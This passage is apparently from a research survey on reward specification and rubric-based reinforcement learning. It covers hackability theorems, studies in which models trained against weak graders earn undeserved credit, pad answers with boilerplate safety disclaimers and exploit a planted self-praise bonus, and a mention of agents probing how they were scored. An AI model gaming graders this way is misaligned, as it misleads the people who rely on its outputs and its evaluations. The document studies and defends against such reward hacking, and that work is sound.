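An incomplete specification would cause no trouble if a higher score never meant worse work. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask how often this is true. They compare policies, which are rules that determine what a system does in each situation, possibly by giving each action a probability. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

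$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the proxy ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing included. Even this can fail when the included rooms differ in value. If the attic is worth 3, the bedroom 2 and the omitted kitchen 1.5, the proxy scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, although those two are worth 3.5 to the owner.

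Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can give each action any probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. The two rewards are like slopes over the same ground. Unless both slopes face the same way, some step goes up one and down the other, and a system that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, because these policies can still be adjusted in every direction.

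The result changes if the system has only a finite set of policies. These are scattered points on the map, and there may be none in the direction where the rewards disagree. Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, even if it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a requester's own rubric is such a proxy.

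Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy gives a low score to some excellent policy that the system would never find. Their example is that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked, and the proofs cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions.

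### Preferences that no standard reward can express

So far, a complete reward might exist even if nobody could write it down. For some tasks there isn't one, at least in the usual form. Suppose the councillor orders two briefs. She will accept costs per passenger or per kilometre, provided that both briefs use the same measure. Her rubric grades each brief separately and adds the scores. Let $p_1$ and $k_1$ be the first brief's scores with each measure, and $p_2$ and $k_2$ the second's. The consistent pairs score $p_1 + p_2$ and $k_1 + k_2$, and the mixed pairs score $p_1 + k_2$ and $k_1 + p_2$. Since

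$$(p_1 + p_2) + (k_1 + k_2) = (p_1 + k_2) + (k_1 + p_2)$$

the consistent pairs can't both beat both mixed pairs, whatever scores she assigns.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A Markov reward, the standard form in reinforcement learning, depends on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. Inexpressible tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. The researchers also sampled random tasks in small environments and found some inexpressible ones in nearly all the settings they tried.

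This is partly a limit on the form of the reward. The councillor could have both briefs graded together, or choose one measure. Designers can also let the reward depend on the full history, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from such a reward may be impractical. For finite environments that the designer knows in advance, Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. A task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

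In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2022) object that some of these counterexamples depend on outcomes that can never occur. They prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two possibilities, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who can't compare justice with mercy violates it, as does a councillor who has no view on whether a thorough brief next month is better than a rough one tomorrow. No specification could faithfully rank the two briefs for her, because she doesn't rank them herself. The other axioms can fail too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows when a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives or a concern for risk.

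### When an incomplete specification is good enough

An unfinished rubric does not necessarily lead to disaster. The strongest negative results assume that the system can choose almost any policy or that it optimizes a fixed proxy as far as possible. In many delegated tasks, at least one of these assumptions does not hold.

Limits on a task may protect what the rubric omits. If the councillor requires at least two paragraphs on the town's own routes, the value of the brief can't fall below its starting point of 4.24, however hard the system pursues evidence. She needs to know that those paragraphs matter, but not their exact value. If the system can only choose among ten approved templates, she can compare her own ranking of the ten with the rubric's.

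Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a stronger restriction, in which the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the counted attributes correctly while the omitted ones stay fixed, any rise in the proxy is a real improvement. The restriction prevents losses but doesn't ensure a gain. A full brief with eight paragraphs on the town's routes has no room for more evidence unless something is cut. If the brief had two paragraphs of evidence, five on the routes and space for three more, the system could fill that space with evidence and raise the value from 3.65 to 4.47. In practice, it is difficult to build a system that leaves alone the many things nobody has listed.

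Designers can also avoid the worst outcomes by limiting how far the system optimises. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the available policies or control the optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards altogether. The brief would be best if it stopped at five paragraphs of evidence, but the rubric score can't show where to stop, so somebody has to check the true value from time to time.

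One can also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. The paper proves that its method of repairing a proxy with feedback prevents this. The work is then no worse than the reference, which may be enough if the reference was already acceptable.

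The requester can also revise the specification as the work proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement under certain conditions. At each review, the proxy must count the attributes where a small increase would currently help most for the resources it uses. The system must not waste resources or change much between reviews. Without the rule against waste, the system could sacrifice a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

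Counting evidence in the brief is right at the start, because an extra paragraph of evidence adds more value than an extra paragraph on the routes. At five paragraphs each, an extra paragraph of either adds the same value, so the councillor should stop there. The brief's value is 4.47 if she reviews it after the system has moved three paragraphs, but falls to 4.00, below its starting value, if she waits until the system has moved seven.

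Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly revising the proxy leads to the best achievable outcome if the system can also hold the omitted attributes constant between reviews, even though no single proxy is complete. They warn that the system must not interfere with the person's ability to revise the proxy. Their model also assumes that the person sees the full state of the world at each review. The councillor would therefore have to read the brief rather than rely on its rubric score, which is 9 at the late review but was only 5 when she should have stopped.

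## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy a rubric?

In the example of the ten-paragraph brief, the rubric score kept rising after the brief started getting worse. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, looked for the same pattern in real training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from the RubricHub collection, and the rubric score was the reward.

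They trained the model twice in each subject and changed only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that Gunjal and colleagues also used, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the answers at intervals, but their verdicts did not affect the training. On the original model's answers, the strong grader agreed with the majority of these checkers on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

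A model can earn an undeserved score because the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. To find the grader's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the checkers grade the same answers with the same rubrics, so that only the grader differed. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the checkers compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric. The checkers were the same in both cases, so a change in their preference points to the rubric.

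### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test questions and listed the criteria that the training grader now passed but had failed at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit all three checkers rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, $N_i$ is 1 if the grader has newly passed it, and $J_i$ is 1 if all three checkers reject it. Suppose the grader newly passes three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2. All three checkers reject the one weighted 3, and two of them reject the one weighted 5. The rate is then 3/10, or 30%. This measure is cautious because a criterion counts as rejected only if all three checkers reject it.

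| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the checkers unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the credit that the model was newly earning. Before training, this grader had wrongly passed about 10% of all medical criteria, according to a majority of the checkers. The two figures have different denominators, but one would expect a large increase, since training also favours answers that the grader scores highly by mistake.

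Larger models had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The checkers gave these models' answers higher rubric scores, but the rate of undeserved credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

GPT-5.4 explained each of the 53,447 undeserved credits in the four main runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. One criterion in the data can illustrate all three groups. It requires an answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood.

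In 36.0% of cases, the grader passed a compound criterion that the answer only partly met, as it would if the answer compared the two increases but omitted the dilution. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated. For instance, an answer might say only that pregnancy dilutes the blood, and the grader might infer the comparison between plasma and red cells. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader matched the topic too loosely, as it would if it passed an answer for mentioning that blood volume changes in pregnancy.

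The graders made the first mistake even though they had been instructed to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

All of these figures depend on the checkers, which are also AI models. In a separate test of agreement with human experts, each checker scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. The strong grader scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers thus became a large one once a model was trained against the grader. But the test used answers from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't establish how accurate the checkers are on answers from a model trained to satisfy a grader.

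### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

The strong grader solved only part of the problem. In medicine, checkers who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same checkers preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on several qualities, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
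| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It covered more of what the rubrics listed, but also contained more padding and errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be an imbalance in the rubrics. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms, a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding a fault, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, the presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and the absence-based ones 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly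 wrong.

The trained model improved on presence-based criteria, which carried most of the weight. The share of these criteria that it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet such a criterion by adding the same sentence about consulting a healthcare provider to every answer.

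This evidence is correlational. When the model's answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more incorrect ones. The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met, so the answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away, though Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step. It may be difficult to do well, since the pitfall criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' AI-written rubrics had no measurable effect.

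The comparison without the rubric also had standards. The checkers had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, to base the rating for factual correctness on the number of errors, and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. A doctor who wanted every possibility listed might prefer the longer answers. The result is still strong evidence that the rubrics omitted things many readers care about, but the size of the preference partly reflects these instructions.

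The same trained model's overall rating fell less on HealthBench questions, to about 0.24 points below the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the smaller effects there are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria have 22.5% of the weight. But the balance of the rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in the overall rating, because the model hadn't trained on those rubrics and the checkers didn't see them when they gave the rating.

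They also trained each setting only once, because of the computing cost, so the results don't show how much a second run might differ.

### Planting a bias in the grader

In an ordinary training run, a grader may have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by planting a known bias. Its system, CHERRL, grades each answer against a rubric and adds a 0.5 bonus if a second grader finds a particular feature, such as self-praise. An answer that scores 0.6 on the rubric and praises itself therefore receives 1.1, more than an answer that scores 0.9 and doesn't. The researchers can track the rubric score separately and see when the model starts to gain the bonus at the expense of that score.

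They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with one of four planted preferences at a time. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, at very different speeds:

| The grader's planted preference | Instruction-following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | from step 116 | from step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | not exploited | from step 68 |
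| A particular layout | from step 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | from step 478 | from step 460 |

Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how common the feature was at the start in successful answers compared with unsuccessful ones. They measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds for an unsuccessful one. Suppose 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds are 10/90 and 17/83, and the ratio is about 0.54, close to the measured values for self-praise (0.53 and 0.57). Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so the early training that improved the answers also discouraged it. Particular words and blessings had ratios near 1 and spread much earlier. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios always started earlier, but there were only three cases per dataset.

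Once a model has found a bias, it seems to exploit it faster the more easily it can produce the feature the bias favors. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the right words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the required layout only 66% of the time. The layout was the only feature that spread slowly.

Self-praise appeared last but did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A bonus this large and consistent is artificial, since real biases are usually subtler and mixed together. However, the biases appeared in the same order when the researchers made the bonus smaller or larger.

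The model in these experiments found the biases by trial and error, but a more capable system might investigate the scoring directly. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

### Better graders and earlier stopping

A stronger grader is the most obvious remedy, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs it improved scores on an outside test, HealthBench. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. But the strong grader costs substantially more to run, and it can't add criteria that the rubric omits. In the science runs, the strong grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 1.65 points to 0.31, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons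 with the original when they were judged without the rubric.

A developer who can't afford a stronger grader could stop training before the answers get worse. The weak grader's score doesn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end. A panel of capable checkers would show this, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal within the model being trained.

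They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how probable the same model would find those answers if it hadn't seen the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\right]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{without}}(o)$ and $\ell_{\text{with}}(o)$ are the average log-probabilities per token of answer $o$ without and with the rubric in view. The difference $\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)$ is normally negative, since the model wrote the answers with the rubric in view. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write that way without the rubric. When the difference stops moving toward zero, training has probably stopped helping.

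This signal closely tracked the checkers' rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. In medical runs with the weak grader, on models of three sizes, stopping when the signal was at its best gave a checkers' rubric score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping when the weak grader's score was highest gave a score between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it.

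Early stopping limits the damage from a bad grader but doesn't help with a bad rubric, because the signal used to decide when to stop measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. In the runs with the strong grader, that signal kept improving through the final checkpoint, even though the checkers judging without the rubric preferred the original model to that checkpoint.

When the original model could see the medical rubrics as it wrote, it scored 0.75 with the checkers. After training with the weak grader, it never scored above 0.38 without the rubrics in view. A requester who already has a rubric may therefore gain more by attaching it to the request than by using it to train a model with a weak grader, at least as measured by the rubric.

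Wang and colleagues tried to detect the problem using an AI agent that reads the training logs. It has access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones to find a feature that has spread, then narrows down when that began. In the six runs where the model exploited the bonus, the agent's estimates of when the spread began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time detected nothing in three of those runs. The agent doesn't fix the reward, and the researchers tested it only on runs with a single bias.

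### Leaving out random criteria

Some criteria recur across thousands of rubrics, such as a requirement that the answer be well organised. A model can learn to meet this criterion by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make such shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, the method randomly leaves some of each rubric's criteria out of the reward. All answers to the same question at that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

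Dropping criteria at random doesn't change, on average, which answers the training favours, but it makes the reward less reliable for an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer beats its rivals on one of ten criteria and another beats them on eight. If half the criteria are dropped at each training step, the first answer loses its lead in half of all steps, while the second always keeps its lead on at least three criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why the method works and don't claim to have established it.

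They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also scored the models on new questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to use. The table gives this second score for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| | No dropout | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score during training | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
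| Medicine, average late in training | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score during training | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average late in training | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout, which leaves out some of the criteria, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. A developer who could find the peak would do better to stop there, because the best score without dropout was well above the late average with it. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a worse late average than using the full rubric, as did giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most.

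The evidence for the smaller gains is weak because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The one setting they repeated was the medical training of the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria left out, where the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training. The single run with all the criteria averaged 23.2, so the apparent 3-point gain in that setting may be chance. The 7-point gain in science is larger than the difference between the repeated runs, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

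Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. One medical rubric, about a common elbow injury in small children, has three criteria on how rare the injury becomes after the age of five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time, so the model usually still earns credit for the same sentence. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria as a block. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is relative to the weaker of the two repeated runs. The block method scored slightly lower than the stronger one.

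Both versions of dropout use only the existing criteria, so neither can make a model avoid a fault that no criterion mentions.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Another remedy is to search the rubric for gaps before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model decides whether the answer has a serious fault. If it does, a third revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

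In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location, but it still wouldn't catch a false population figure. RubricCraft's repairs relied instead on differences between ordinary attempts, and those attempts may never include a deliberately bad one.

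The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request gave the better answer a higher score in 70.1% of pairs, with ties counted as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was only 71.7%, perhaps because some repairs then addressed faults that no answer had and penalised good work. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one set of tasks, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more.

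The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests and compared RubricArmor with four other ways of writing rubrics. RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures, though sometimes narrowly. On a test of general helpfulness that adjusts for length, the smallest model won 24.3% of comparisons after training with RubricArmor's rubrics and 22.8% with those from the next-best method. For the most capable of the three models, the figures were 42.4% and 42.2%.

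RubricArmor's advantage held on the measures that adjust for length and formatting, which its developers call indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. They didn't report whether the rubric score and answer quality diverged during training, which the other experiments did report. Their system also relies on an AI model to detect faults, so any fault the model misses will remain after every round.

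### Updating the criteria during training

An attacker that works before training may not anticipate the shortcuts that the model later finds, so some researchers revise the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between answers, and *DR Tulu* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trains a research system with rubrics that change as training proceeds. Mahmoud and colleagues summarise the argument that a rubric written beforehand can miss behaviour that appears only as the model changes. They list online updates among their next steps but didn't test them.

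Comparing two drafts of the councillor's brief late in training might show that one fills a page with disclaimers and the other doesn't. A new criterion could then penalise the disclaimers, but this works only while some drafts still lack them.

Shan and Shao warn that when the criteria and the model change in response to each other, the criteria can drift from their original purpose. Scores also become harder to compare, because a model that earned 0.6 last week and 0.7 today may have improved or may have faced an easier rubric. To tell the difference, the developer would need a fixed outside test, preferably one that doesn't use the rubric.

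## Why do open-ended goals resist specification?

A fixed outside test requires somebody to know what success would look like. The councillor who wants a brief on electric buses roughly knows this. Her rubric may have gaps, but the brief has four pages and a delivery date, and someone can read it and decide whether it is good enough. If she asked an AI system to keep improving the town's transport, she couldn't name an end date or a test the work would have to pass. Such a goal is open-ended, which is different from being long. Turning a million printed timetables into database tables would take far longer than writing the brief, but the job would end with the last timetable.

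### The broom and the cauldron

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, has tried to define the opposite of an open-ended goal. *Task (AI goal)*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

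Some goals look like tasks but aren't. In a Disney cartoon, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose he had set a deadline of 1 pm, and the broom chose whatever plan had the highest expected value of

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This goal covers only one cauldron and a few hours, and $U$ can be at most 1. But the expected value of $U$ is the probability that the cauldron is full, and the broom can never be completely certain that it is, because its camera may be faulty or its memory wrong. Adding another bucket of water makes a full cauldron slightly more probable, which raises the expected value of $U$.

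For example, when the cauldron first looks full, the broom might be 99% sure that it is, and each extra bucket might halve the remaining doubt. The expected value then rises from 0.99 to 0.995 to 0.9975 without ever reaching 1, so the broom always gains by pouring more. The deadline limits how long the broom works, but not how much effort it puts in before then.

Mickey could penalize the broom for effort. If each bucket carried a penalty of 0.001, the broom would stop after three extra buckets, because a fourth would raise the probability that the cauldron is full by only about 0.0006. But this penalty applies only to buckets. The broom might also raise that probability by barring the workshop door so that nobody can empty the cauldron, and it would incur no penalty for doing so unless Mickey had thought to include one.

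Arbital suggests having the broom accept any plan with an expected value of at least 0.95, carry it out and stop. This appears to make the goal a task, since further effort would not satisfy the rule better. However, the rule permits wasteful plans as well as modest ones. Flooding the workshop would also have a more than 95% chance of filling the cauldron, and the rule does not cover anything the broom does after 1 pm.

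### Painting the cars and nothing else

A safe limited task therefore needs further conditions. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) sets out several of them using the example of asking an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to paint every car on Earth pink. Such a system would be capable enough to find loopholes that no ordinary painter could use. It should paint the cars without also painting everything that might conceivably be a car, and without building machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done.

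One condition is low impact. "Large effect" may be easier to define than "bad effect", and a system that avoids all large effects will also avoid the large bad ones. But a system could minimise change by freezing everything within its reach, or by altering people's brains so that they don't notice a change, such as their cars turning pink. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a related problem: an agent penalised for effects on the world has a reason to stop other people from causing them. Somebody also has to decide which effects count, because any action changes countless physical details, most of which nobody cares about. Picking out the important ones requires some of the human values that the measure was supposed to avoid relying on.

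The system should also stop safely when somebody presses a button. Switching it off isn't enough if it has already built machines that keep running. Yudkowsky suggests calling a plan abortable if the system can quickly turn it into a low-impact plan at any point, so this condition depends on the previous one. Ordinary projects have the same problem. A town that stops halfway through converting its bus depot from diesel to electric may have no buses.

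Low impact doesn't guarantee moderation, because a system might go to extremes to push its impact as close to zero as possible. Yudkowsky therefore adds mild optimisation. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a system that paints one car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Accepting any plan that scores above 0.95 doesn't ensure this, because the rule would also accept a plan to build a second system that maximises without limit, as long as the second system fills the cauldron.

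Other conditions concern what the system learns from examples. If people show it twenty burritos, it should make a twenty-first much like them, even if nobody has shown it a poisonous burrito labelled as wrong. Yudkowsky calls this conservatism. The system's concept of a burrito has to be narrow enough to exclude poison but wide enough to allow one that isn't an exact copy. Where the examples fit more than one simple concept, the system should ask which is meant. In his illustration, every photograph with a camouflaged tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph without one on a cloudy day, so the system has to notice both differences before it can ask which one matters.

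Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes this approach in comments on the same page. He would have the system learn most of these conditions. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn to avoid such plans without anyone defining a side effect. He thinks it strange to start by solving each problem by hand. One reason to do so anyway, given in an exchange headed *Low impact*, is that designers of a limited system may not want to make it intelligent enough for them to take all this learning for granted.

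Developers of language models have mostly used an approach closer to Christiano's, in which people and AI models judge what systems do. This avoids defining impact, but it makes the conditions only as dependable as the graders, and a system trained against a weak grader learns to satisfy the grader. The disagreement is also limited to goals that have an end, such as a pink car, where everyone involved knows what the result should be.

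### Companies, research and products

Running a company has no agreed endpoint. The owner of a bus company could ask an AI system to earn a profit of one million this year, which would give the task an end and a way to test success. But the system could meet the target by postponing repairs and selling the spare buses. The owner might add a condition about the state of the fleet in December, but she would still care about how the company does afterwards. A threshold solves part of the problem for a broom told to fill a cauldron, because nobody wants more than a full cauldron. The owner chooses a profit target as a convenient stopping point, and somebody must choose another in January.

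Original research may have a clear end, such as a finished paper, but much of its value appears later or depends on its being new. A rubric can require a fair comparison and enough data, but nobody can write one that describes the finding in detail without already having the finding. Some goals can still be specified exactly. For example, a mathematician can state a conjecture without knowing how to prove it, and a program can check the proof. Specification is hardest when the researcher must also decide which result would be worth having.

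Reviewers can disagree even about the quality of a finished paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees review the same submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI system trained to get papers accepted would therefore learn from a very noisy signal, and would do so before anyone knew whether the work was useful.

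Designing a product raises a different problem, because the requester works out her standards by looking at the designs. Someone who orders a ticket machine may discover only from a prototype that she minds how long it takes to give change. This is the criteria drift described earlier. But she can judge a prototype as soon as she sees it, so several rounds of feedback can help a great deal.

More rounds with the requester would help less with the research, because she also doesn't know whether other people will build on the result. They wouldn't give the bus company an endpoint either. Many real goals combine these difficulties, such as designing a new product that will still sell in five years.

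### Making an open question gradable

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue in *QUBRIC* that an open question limits how good its rubric can be. Good answers to "explain machine learning", for example, vary so much that no list could cover them all, so the rubric's author falls back on vague criteria, which graders apply inconsistently. In their data, graders disagreed on 12.1% of verdicts for the quarter of questions whose answers varied least and 17.6% for the quarter whose answers varied most. The relationship was weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

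One remedy is to narrow the question. A language model that did this without further guidance often cited a guideline, glossary or other document that didn't exist or that the answering model couldn't consult. For example, one user asked what level of testosterone is safe in men, and the model changed this to a question about the upper limit of the normal range in a named medical guideline that the user had never mentioned. Two of the rubric's criteria required an exact figure and an explicit attribution to the guideline, and all four sample answers failed both. None of the six criteria separated one answer from another, so the rubric was useless for training.

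QUBRIC narrows the question differently. Several strong models first answer the original question, and the procedure extracts the main points of their answers. It then selects one or two of these points and builds a realistic situation in which they form the core of the only correct answer. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre. The new criteria included ruling out natural causes and checking for outside sources of the hormone. This time, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the sample answers.

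Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 8,000 such questions. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, its score rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original, open questions instead lowered it to 68.6. When the researchers kept the realistic situations but left out the main points, the score was 73.6, which kept most of the gain over the open questions. The score for following exact format instructions fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3.

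These results are good for training, where the questions are only practice, but less helpful to the person who asked. The man who wanted to know about safe testosterone levels was not a sports doctor with an athlete's test results, so a perfect answer to the new question might not help him. The procedure makes a question gradable by replacing it with a narrower one, which is determined by the strong models' answers. A requester who did the same to work she meant to delegate would get a better rubric, but it would be for a different job from the one she wanted done.

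### Research plans, benchmark scores and finished papers

Three recent experiments, in which AI systems were assigned parts of a researcher's work, differ in how much of that work could be measured.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. One goal was to find a way to automatically improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Its criteria required the method to work for many tools and to stop revising the instructions at a sensible point. The model in training received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model also received the criteria and graded the plan. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines,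 such as being specific and cost-efficient. The researchers limited plans to 750 words because plans had kept getting longer in early runs.

The researchers then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans by the trained and the original model for 100 goals, with three experts on each. These comparisons took 225 hours in all. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Their preferences on particular qualities were more mixed:

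| Quality | How often experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Investigates thoroughly | 72.5% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
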